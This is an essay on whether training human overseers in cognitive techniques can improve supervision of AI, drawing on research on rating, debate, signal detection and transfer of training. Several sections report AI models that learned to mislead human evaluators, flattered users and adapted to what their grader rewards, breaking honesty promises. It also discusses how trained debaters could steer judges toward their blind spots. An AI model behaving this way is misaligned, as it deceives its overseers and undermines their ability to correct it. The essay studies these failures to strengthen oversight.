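# Can Trained Cognitive Techniques Raise Human Overseers' Capacity to Supervise AI?

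## What an overseer does and what it would mean to train one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor what an AI system produces or does and step in when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. AI developers also rely on it while they are still building a system, because the model learns partly from human judgements of its answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a role that someone must deliberately hold, and that person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. An overseer, then, is a person who judges an AI system's output or conduct and whose judgement changes what the system does or learns.

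In many subjects, AI systems now know more than the people who oversee them. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. Many of these methods change the procedure, for example by having a second AI system criticise the first. The other possibility is to improve the judge, but there is little groundwork for this. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgement enters at every stage of training and supervising a model, yet the psychology of that judgement remains little studied. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checks that need expertise the checker lacks. Practice could plausibly ease some of these, though it is hard to see how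 it would settle contested values.

### Rating, checking and watching

Some overseers rate outputs that developers then use to train a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a round of training whose rewards included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive acts, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the failure to a combination of changes, including the use of these clicks, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not named flattery as the problem. The company released the update anyway because a small group of users had liked it in trials.

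Other overseers check a piece of work before anyone uses it. In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews routine prescriptions under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may prescribe on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The physician catches individual mistakes and also decides, by the 250th case, whether most later renewals can go without human review.

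The remaining job is to watch a system as it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Usage data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant even more freedom. Users may do this because the product has earned their trust or because their vigilance is fading, and the figures do not separate the two. The person watching an agent has to decide while the work is under way, whereas a rater or a checker can often put a hard case aside for later.

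### Why a rater's mistakes spread

A rater who misses a fault helps teach the model that the fault is acceptable, whereas a checker who misses it lets through one bad piece of work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. This reinforces whatever raters approve of, whether or not it is good. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example. Raters can tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is only by checking the references, an expensive step that rating schemes leave out.

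Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can amplify a small bias among raters. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the untrained model agrees half the time with users who state a false belief, and raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into scores, then gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers receive one reward and all correcting answers another, the trained model agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The same formula implies that a model that almost never endorsed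 the falsehood before training changes very little.

Raters' random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors they share do not, and quality checks that compare raters with one another will miss them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces one source of shared error to raters' working conditions, which can bias a whole group in the same direction.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model with reinforcement learning affects people's ability to judge its work. Thirty-five experienced readers judged a model's answers about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computing students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each. All had practised on warm-up examples. The training barely increased how often the models were right. But readers accepted 65.1%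 of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%, under one of the two reward schemes for the reading task, and the students' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Although nobody had set out to build a misleading model, the models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. The exact figures may not hold for current systems, because the models were small, the time limits were tight, and the programming experiment used two easy software tests as a stand-in for human ratings.

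### Technique, knowledge, selection and tools

Suppose the Utah scheme needed its physicians to catch more bad renewals. It could teach them a trained technique, which is a mental procedure that a person learns by instruction or practice and then uses without outside help. For example, they could learn to list the reasons a renewal might be wrong before looking at the system's verdict. The scheme could instead teach them more pharmacology, give them software that highlights drug interactions, or test a hundred physicians on planted errors and keep the best ten. Keeping the best ten would improve the panel without making any individual physician more skilled.

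Any of these might raise the catch rate by the same amount, but they have different prospects. Subject knowledge helps only while the overseer still knows something that the AI system gets wrong. Selection is soon limited by the ability of the best available people. A tool built on AI may share the blind spots of the system under review. Techniques are attractive because an overseer could in principle apply them to a subject nobody has prepared for, but whether techniques transfer in this way is an empirical question.

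Experiments can easily mistake the effect of one of these for the effect of another. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier research that had seemed to show simple oversight procedures working, and found that the human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A study that compares keen volunteers who took a course with people who did not has a similar flaw, because the volunteers may have been better judges before the course began. Assigning people to the course at random removes this flaw.

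### Measuring a better judge

Psychologists express the benefit of training as an effect size, d. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve and trained judges beat untrained ones by d = 0.5, the average trained judge does better than about 69% of untrained judges. At d = 0.2 the figure is 58%, close to the 50% expected if training had no effect.

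An effect size applies only to the task on which it was measured. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the one practised, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it. An overseer who practises spotting invented references in medical summaries shows near transfer if they also get better at spotting them in legal summaries. If the same practice also helped them notice a badly designed experiment, or halt a programming agent at the right moment, that would be far transfer.

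The catch rate is a poor measure on its own, since anyone can catch every bad output by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory, which the author of *Can we trust the judge?* proposes to apply to people judging AI debates, deals with this by splitting performance in two. Each output gives the judge some impression of fault, stronger on average for bad outputs than for good ones, and the judge objects once the impression passes a certain strength. That cut-off is the response criterion: how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before objecting. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the judge tells bad from good whatever the cut-off. If impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

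d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, F is the share of good outputs that the judge flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For a judge who flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. Two other judges show what can happen after a training course. The last column supposes a batch of 100 outputs, 10 of them bad.

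| Judge | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | d′ | Result in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 8 caught, 18 false alarms |
| More suspicious | about 92% | 40% | 1.68 | 9 caught, 36 false alarms |
| More discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 9 caught, 9 false alarms |

The suspicious judge and the discerning judge catch the same nine faults, but the suspicious one raises four times as many false alarms and is no better than before at telling good from bad. A stern warning about AI errors could produce that result and pass for successful training. Greater suspicion is much easier to produce than greater sensitivity, and the job sometimes needs it, if missing a fault is far worse than wasting a check.

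### The search for superjudges

The case for training people as well as machines goes back to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI. Their 2019 paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, starts with the plan of teaching AI systems human values by asking people many questions. People answer such questions badly when they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge, or face a problem that takes more thinking than they can do. Irving and Askell therefore turn to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, only to see that the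 reply answers the objection. Irving and Askell hypothesize that when both systems play as well as possible, the winning answers will be true and useful.

Whether that holds depends on the judge, because debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have invented, and will drop a bias once a debater points it out. A weak judge rewards the debater who appeals to their bias, so training produces debaters who are better at exploiting it. From this Irving and Askell conjecture that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. They call this "only intuition" and say it could fail if the zone between success and failure is very wide, or if the threshold varies so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many. If they are right, a modest gain from training the judge could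 matter enormously for one just below the threshold and hardly at all for one far below it.

Irving and Askell base their hope on an analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who out-predicted many professionals and whose skill improved with practice. Perhaps researchers could likewise "find, train, or assemble" superjudges. Irving and Askell ask how well untrained people judge, whether any screening method can identify good judges, and whether ability in one domain carries over to others. They ask which kinds of training help, such as practice, debiasing, argument mapping or tournaments. They also want to know which questions people answer best, what restrictions on debaters would make judging easier, and whether teams judge better than individuals.

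The value of training a judge depends heavily on whether the skill transfers to questions without known answers. Debate is meant for questions with no ground truth, meaning no independently known correct answer to score a judgement against. Researchers can measure a judge's skill only on questions whose answers they know, and must then trust it to hold on the rest. Irving and Askell concede that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but suggest that skill in weighing arguments might transfer even when knowledge does not.

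Irving and Askell proposed to start with people as both debaters and judges. In one of their informal trials, a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was watching believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the truthful side. The procedure had changed, but the judges had no training. Irving and Askell also recognized that human debaters might lie poorly, and a judge's success against them would then prove little about how the judge would do against a capable machine. They could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgements.

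The UK AI Security Institute has since taken up several of these questions. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks, for instance, whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, or to let raters confer before they decide. Irving, now at the institute, has become less hopeful about training alone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, lists careful selection and training of judges among measures that are "likely to be insufficient" because, it argues, human judgement is fundamentally limited. The paper does not measure this limit, so it remains an open question how much training can improve judges before they reach it.

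### Three tests for a training programme

A programme meant to make better overseers must pass three tests. The gain must be large in d or d′, not merely in the number of objections. It must transfer to subjects and kinds of error that the training left out. And it must persist when overseers supervise a more capable system that its developers have optimised to win approval.

The last of these is peculiar to AI, because a rater's approval shapes the next model's mistakes, whereas a radiographer's practice does not make the next tumour harder to see. Sensitivity therefore depends on the outputs as much as on the judge. If further training of the model halved the average difference in impression between its bad answers and its good ones, the judge with a d′ of 1.68 would be no less skilled and would still flag 20% of good answers, but would now flag only 50% of bad ones. Something like this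 probably happened to the readers whom Wen and colleagues recruited. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, so their readiness to object had no obvious reason to change.

Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that optimising for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A low overall error rate offers limited protection. The UK institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally ask. Trained debaters could steer towards unusual questions, most of which the judge would get wrong. Teaching judges each trick as it comes to light is not enough either, if *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is right that retraining a model against known exploits cannot reliably stop it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses.

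Some evidence suggests that models learn to adapt their behavior to whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what the model's grader rewards. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader was a program, so the result applies to human judges only by analogy. Still, it suggests that scores on naturally occurring mistakes will overstate a trained judge's ability, and that a better test would use the mistakes that remain after a model has trained against judges who took the same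 course.

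## Why practice brings large gains that stay within one task

In May 1978 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began an experiment with Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. He heard random digits at a rate of one per second and repeated them in order. If he got a string right, the next was one digit longer, and if he got it wrong, the next was one digit shorter. At first he could recall about seven digits, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice he could recall 79, according to Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). But when the experimenters switched him to letters three months into the practice, he could recall only about six consonants.

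Training for overseers could easily have the same result, with a very large improvement on the course's exercises and none on the work that follows. Whether it does depends on what people learn when they practise. Faloon's case is unusually informative about this because he regularly described his thoughts after a trial.

### How Faloon remembered eighty digits

Faloon mostly repeated the digits to himself for the first four days. On the fourth day, with a span of eight or nine digits, he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped past ten. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to treat groups of digits as race times. He coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, meaning several items that a person remembers as one unit because they have already learned the pattern. He later coded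 groups that could not be times as ages or dates, such as 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3.

In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) describe a direct test of this explanation. When Faloon's span was about 16 and he had not yet thought of using ages, they gave him strings that contained no possible running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When they gave him strings made up entirely of running times, his span rose by more than 25%.

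Coding alone cannot account for a span of 80 digits. If a person can hold seven items and each is a chunk of four digits, the span should stop at 28. Another volunteer coded digits as dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved about as fast as Faloon at first, but stalled at about 18 digits, or four chunks, and gave up after roughly 100 hours.

She never developed what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a prepared arrangement in long-term memory with a place for each chunk. Before every trial Faloon decided how to divide the string into groups of four digits, then groups of three, then a last few digits to repeat to himself. At recall he went through the places in order. He began to confuse the order of the groups when there were more than about four in a row, so he combined them into larger groups, and later grouped those as well.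 His reaction times fit this description. When the experimenters named one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds if both belonged to the same larger group and 10.1 seconds if they did not.

Faloon had essentially finished both his codes and his retrieval structure after 100 hours, but his span continued to rise. Chase and Ericsson attribute the later gains to each code coming to mind faster, which left him more time for the next, though they admit that they had little data on this.

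Skilled-memory theory combines coding, a retrieval structure and faster access. According to the theory, Faloon had learned to store almost the whole string in long-term memory within seconds, and his short-term memory never grew. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a string, he lost only the last few digits, the ones he had been repeating to himself. His coded groups stayed at three or four digits throughout, as Chase and Ericsson (1979) note in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*. Practice with digits gave him no advantage with letters because he had no codes for them.

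Other people can learn the method. Chase and Ericsson taught it to a second runner, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits through a programme based on the theory. Faloon's gains also carried over somewhat to other digit tests, on which he matched lifelong memory experts. This evidence comes from a handful of people who practised for hundreds of hours, so it shows how far practice can go but is little guide to what an average recruit would gain.

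### Memory routes and imagined abacuses

Larger trials have used the method of loci, a technique from ancient Greece and Rome. A person pictures each item to be remembered and imagines placing the pictures in order along a familiar route, such as a tour of their living room. To recall the items, they imagine walking the route again, so it serves the same purpose as Faloon's retrieval structure. According to *Delaying memory decline*, memory contest champions rely on this method, and one of them can memorise a shuffled pack of cards in under 20 seconds.

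Dresler and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory*, randomly assigned 51 people with no experience of mnemonic techniques to the method of loci, working-memory exercises, or no training. The loci group practised for half an hour a day over six weeks, about 20 hours in total. Before training, they could recall fewer than half the words on a 72-word list. Afterwards, they could recall more than 60, and they kept most of that gain four months later. The other two groups improved far less. Ordinary people can therefore make very large gains in weeks, at least on lists of words.

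Such gains do not imply a better memory in general. Chao Lu once set a Guinness World Record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, yet Hu, Ericsson and colleagues found in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* that he could repeat no more digits than most people when he heard them at the standard pace, which left too little time for his technique. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images improved their short-term memory, but the gain generalised only to a limited extent. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (2025), a review and meta-analysis, describes changes in brain networks after this kind of training. These changes do not show that memory has improved in general, because learning any demanding skill could change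 the brain in a similar way, even if the skill helped with nothing else.

Mental abacus is a harder test, because it trains a skill that schools value for its own sake. Children first learn to calculate on a real abacus and then on an imagined one. In the literature review *Cognitive training using the abacus*, most of the studies of children reported better arithmetic. Some also reported better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, but part of that evidence is only correlational.

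Barner and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, followed 204 children in a three-year randomised trial. The children who learned mental abacus became better at arithmetic than those who did not, but their working memory and other basic abilities were no better. Children who began with better spatial working memory gained more from the lessons. That could explain why abacus experts often have good memories, since people with good memories would be more likely to become experts.

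### What experts see that beginners miss

Chess masters' memory for positions works in much the same way, though nobody taught them a memory technique. After five or ten seconds with a position from a real game, a master can rebuild it almost perfectly, whereas a novice recalls three or four pieces. In experiments that Chase and Ericsson review, Chase and Herbert Simon placed the pieces at random, and players at every skill level recalled them poorly. The masters' advantage came from knowing thousands of arrangements, each of which they remembered as a chunk.

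Programmers show the same effect. Experienced programmers who studied the printout of a real program recalled about 18 lines perfectly, but only 6 when the lines were scrambled. Their mistakes with the real program often preserved what it did, such as replacing a variable's name with another one throughout. They had remembered the program's purpose and worked out some of the lines from it.

Recognition also depends on what people think they are looking at. Go and gomoku use the same board and black and white stones, but a go player tries to surround the opponent's stones and a gomoku player tries to get five in a row. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people both games and then showed them one position twice, rotated and with the colours swapped so that nobody noticed it was the same. People who believed it came from a game of go remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered for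 go, and those who believed it came from gomoku favoured the gomoku stones by a similar margin. An overseer who has practised looking for one kind of fault may therefore notice less of the evidence for another, even on the same page.

### Attempts to raise general capacity

All this expertise is narrow because it consists of particular patterns and procedures. A more ambitious idea is to train an ability that many tasks draw on, such as working memory. In the n-back task, a common exercise for working memory, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. If practice improves working memory, it should also help with reasoning, reading and anything else that requires keeping several things in mind. This would be ideal for overseers, since the benefit would last through any change in the AI system.

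*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises the effect sizes in g, which measures gains in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. Training brought a gain of about 0.8 on tasks identical or very similar to the practised ones, which puts the average trained person ahead of 79% of untrained people. The gain was about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, enough to put the average trained person ahead of 62%. It averaged less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic, which puts that person ahead of at most 54%.

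These last figures come from studies with active control groups, whose members do another activity instead of nothing. People who know they have had special training may try harder on the final test or expect to do well, and an active control group gives both sides similar reasons to do so. *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis* cites an earlier review in which working-memory training raised scores on nonverbal ability by 0.38 compared with untreated groups and by 0.00 compared with active control groups.

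Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also looked for a link between gains in working memory and gains elsewhere. If training helped reasoning by enlarging working memory, the studies with the biggest improvements in working memory should also have shown the biggest improvements elsewhere, but they did not.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled meta-analyses covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. It found that working-memory training improved other memory tasks with an effect size of 0.30, or 0.24 in studies with active controls. The effect on non-memory tasks was 0.12, and only 0.03 with active controls. The table gives the paper's far-transfer results for several kinds of training, before correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes.

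| Training and trainees | Far transfer, all studies | Far transfer, active controls only |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Music lessons, children | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Chess lessons, children | 0.13 | 0.05 |

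Most of the effects shrink towards zero, though the action-game effect does not, and the chess figure is based on only three studies. The results for children who took chess or music lessons fit the earlier conclusion of *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) that better-designed studies report smaller effects. Chess players and musicians score above average on intelligence tests, but this is probably because able people are more likely to take up these pursuits and stay with them.

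Commercial programmes have done no better. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, pooled 50 studies of this widely sold working-memory course and found near-zero effects on far-transfer tests. Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that companies cite for their products and found extensive evidence of improvement on the trained tasks, less on closely related ones, and little on distant tasks or in everyday life. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reached the same conclusion about later work with commercial games such as Lumosity and BrainHQ. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reports that general exercises of this kind do not appear to improve athletes' performance on the field either.

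### The case for the defence

Defenders of working-memory training dispute why its measured gains shrink in studies with active controls. Researchers choose their own control groups, so these studies may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the country or participants' pay. If expectation explained the difference, people in active control groups should improve more between the two tests than people who did nothing. In the defenders' own data on n-back training they did not, and studies that included both kinds of control group found no difference between them. The gap arose because the trained groups, for some reason, improved more in studies with untreated controls. The defenders therefore stand by an effect on reasoning of about 0.24, though they concede that this may be too small to matter in practice.

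This is a good argument against blaming expectation for the whole gap. It doesn't show that training enlarges a general capacity, because we don't know why the trained groups improved in only some of the studies. Some of the most favourable results are also hard to believe. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reviews the studies of adults and notes that the five largest effects came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and there is no obvious reason why a few weeks of a different activity should make people worse at reasoning. The same paper reports a new randomised trial with both active and passive controls, which found no transfer.

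Sala and colleagues put the median sample size in this field at about 20 people per group, but a study would need around 175 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With groups of 20, only implausibly large effects are likely to reach statistical significance, so published significant effects will tend to be larger than the true ones.

Another objection is that programmes differ, and an average over all of them could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala reply that results vary between programmes no more than they would by chance. They conclude that far transfer does not exist, and put its true average at 0.00. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the corrections for publication bias gave no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally carried forward whichever estimate was closest to zero. A test for differences between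 programmes could also easily miss one that works when some entries rest on three or four studies. Four of the 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training listed in *Training Willpower* found significant far transfer.

The first of these problems does not affect the uncorrected figures with active controls, which are still very small. An oversight programme would train adults, and their far-transfer figure is 0.09. At that size, the average trained person would score higher than about 54% of untrained people. Even near transfer is weak in adults, who gained 0.15 on other memory tasks, compared with 0.43 for typically developing children. If any programme had a large general effect, studies would probably have found it by now.

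Some of the more promising results come from teaching people strategies instead of having them exercise a capacity. In *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, Chan, Mueller and Masson (2019) taught children aged six to nine to repeat items to themselves, to group them by meaning, or both. All three groups did better than an active control group on a problem-solving task that was new to them. The children may simply have applied the same strategies to the new task, and with 64 children across four groups, the trial is too small to be strong evidence.

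### Shared elements and the changing task

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1901. They argued that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, such as facts, steps in a procedure, or things a person perceives. Race times help with any test that uses digits, but not with tests that use letters. An imagined abacus helps with sums. N-back practice helps with other tasks that involve keeping track of a list, perhaps because people discover tricks that work for lists.

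Gains from practice are tied to the method a person uses as well as to the task. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998) argue in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that the learning curve, in which people speed up quickly at first and then more slowly, applies to each strategy separately. Two people who practise the same sums by different methods are learning different skills, and someone who switches methods starts on a new curve.

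The time that practice saves on a task depends on how much of the task consists of the practiced step. Suppose practice halves the time an overseer needs to trace a reference. If tracing references takes up 60% of the time spent checking a medical summary, the whole job takes 30% less time. If it takes up 10% of the time spent reviewing an experiment, the saving is 5%. An overseer who watches a programming agent delete files has no references to trace, so the practice saves no time.

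The theory's obvious weakness is that anyone can explain a result afterward by saying that the tasks did or did not share elements. For the theory to help someone design a course, researchers have to identify the elements in advance, as Chase and Ericsson did when they predicted which strings of digits Faloon would find hard. Nobody has a comparable list for overseeing an AI system. Drawing one up would be a sensible first step, because it would show which parts of the job recur from one system to the next.

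Some parts of the work recur whichever model is being supervised. An overseer who checks summaries will always need to compare claims with sources, so practice at that should keep its value. Familiarity with a particular model's mistakes is less likely to last. Those mistakes may disappear when the developer retrains the model, and the overseer would then lose most of the advantage, as chess masters do when they try to recall randomly placed pieces. Retraining may even favor mistakes the overseer doesn't recognize, because the model earns approval by avoiding the familiar ones. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment faced something like this when the trained model produced faulty programs that passed the simple tests they usually ran.

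Experience can also change how people work in a way that makes the problem harder to notice. Chase and Ericsson describe a study by Rayner of people who learned gomoku over five weeks. The players at first worked through the possible moves, then gradually switched to looking for patterns whose winning replies they already knew. This made them faster, and it would make an overseer faster too. But an overseer who relies on recognition may miss a new kind of fault because it doesn't look familiar, while a beginner who still works through every step might catch it.

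Practice also takes time. Faloon took about 100 hours to perfect his codes, and the task of recalling random digits stayed the same throughout. If developers replace a model every few months, an overseer who needs 100 hours to learn its typical faults will spend much of the time it is in use learning them. It would make more sense to devote most of the practice to procedures that will still apply to later models, to vary the exercises, and to test people only on kinds of fault that the course left out.

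How widely a procedure can be used depends on how many problems contain the step it handles. A code for race times has few uses, but a rule such as "ask how large the sample was" applies to medicine, sport and the testing of AI systems. This may be why instruction in reasoning is a partial exception to the failure of far transfer.

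## Reasoning methods that carry over to new problems

Early in the twentieth century, most psychologists gave up on teaching general reasoning, largely because of Thorndike's experiments on transfer, which tested skills such as estimating the areas of rectangles. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan thought they had given up too soon. People already apply rough versions of some rules about evidence to lotteries and card games, so a lesson that sharpens such a rule might help wherever the rule is relevant.

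Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried this on 347 adults and high-school students from suburban New Jersey, using lessons of about 25 minutes. They randomly assigned small groups to different lessons. One lesson taught the law of large numbers, which is that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to the population. People read four pages about it, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue and 30% red and record how far each sample was from the true mix. Another lesson consisted of three everyday problems with worked answers. Some groups had both lessons, some had only a one-sentence definition of the law, and some had no training.

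Everyone then wrote answers to the same set of problems, 15 of which called for the law. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. The researchers counted how many answers used any statistical idea, and how many of those used it well.

| Lesson | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
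|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule, gumballs and examples | 64% | 71% |

The rise from 42% to 64% is an effect of about d = 0.5, by the usual conversion from percentages. The gain transferred unusually widely. The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as sports results, but the gain was just as large on problems about personal impressions, such as which college a student would enjoy. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, different groups studied examples from different domains, and no group did especially well in the domain it had studied.

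That test was easy, though, because it immediately followed the lesson and its instructions told trained people that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues removed both advantages in a telephone survey. They called the men enrolled in an introductory statistics course, a random half in the first week of term and the rest in the last week, and said they were collecting opinions about sport. When asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season, 16% gave a statistical explanation in the first week and 37% in the last, an effect of about d = 0.6. Answers to a similar question about batting averages also improved, but answers to two other questions did not, and the researchers could not say why. They also did not call students who had spent the term on some other course, so part of the gain could have come from a few more months at university.

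### A worked problem

The rookie's decline illustrates regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. In another test problem, Bert inspects the 900 welds that a machine makes each day, about 80% of which are perfect. On some days the first ten are all perfect, yet the day's total of perfect welds is hardly higher than usual, and people have to explain why.

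Suppose the machine is equally good every day. The chance that the first ten welds are all perfect is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so Bert will see a perfect start roughly one day in nine. On such a day, each of the remaining 890 welds still has an 80% chance of being perfect, so he should expect 10 + 0.8 × 890 = 722 perfect welds, compared with 720 on an average day.

An overseer who checks ten of an AI system's answers and finds them all sound has only weak evidence that the system is reliable, since a system that gets a fifth of its answers wrong will pass that check about one time in nine. Regression to the mean can also mislead whoever trains the overseers. If a manager sends the lowest-scoring reviewers on a course, their scores will probably rise on the next test even if the course taught them nothing.

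### Why these rules travel

Longer training can have larger effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan, and again two years later. One question describes a mayor who boasts that crime has fallen 12% under his police chief, and asks which fact would most undercut the boast. The answer is that crime fell 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. On such questions, psychology students improved greatly and medical students substantially, while law and chemistry students did not improve. Ordinary verbal reasoning improved slightly in all four fields, so general maturity does not explain the difference.

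In a replication at UCLA, first-year students in the social branches of psychology scored 41% on these questions and third-years scored 64%. Chemistry students scored 29% in their first year and 34% in their third. The groups were small, with 17 first-year and 15 third-year psychology students. Students also choose their own fields, and those who choose psychology may be readier to learn this kind of reasoning. But the pattern fits what the courses contained. Medical teachers asked their students whether a diagnostic test was worth paying for, given how often its results were misleading, while chemistry students seldom had to deal with uncertain or complex causes in their first two years.

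Some abstract rules don't transfer at all. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. Only about 20% of people give the correct answer, A and 7. About 60% solve the same puzzle when it concerns permission, in the form "to take action A, one must first satisfy condition P". In research that Lehman and colleagues describe, an entire course in formal logic did not improve people's performance on such puzzles, but brief instruction in how obligations work did.

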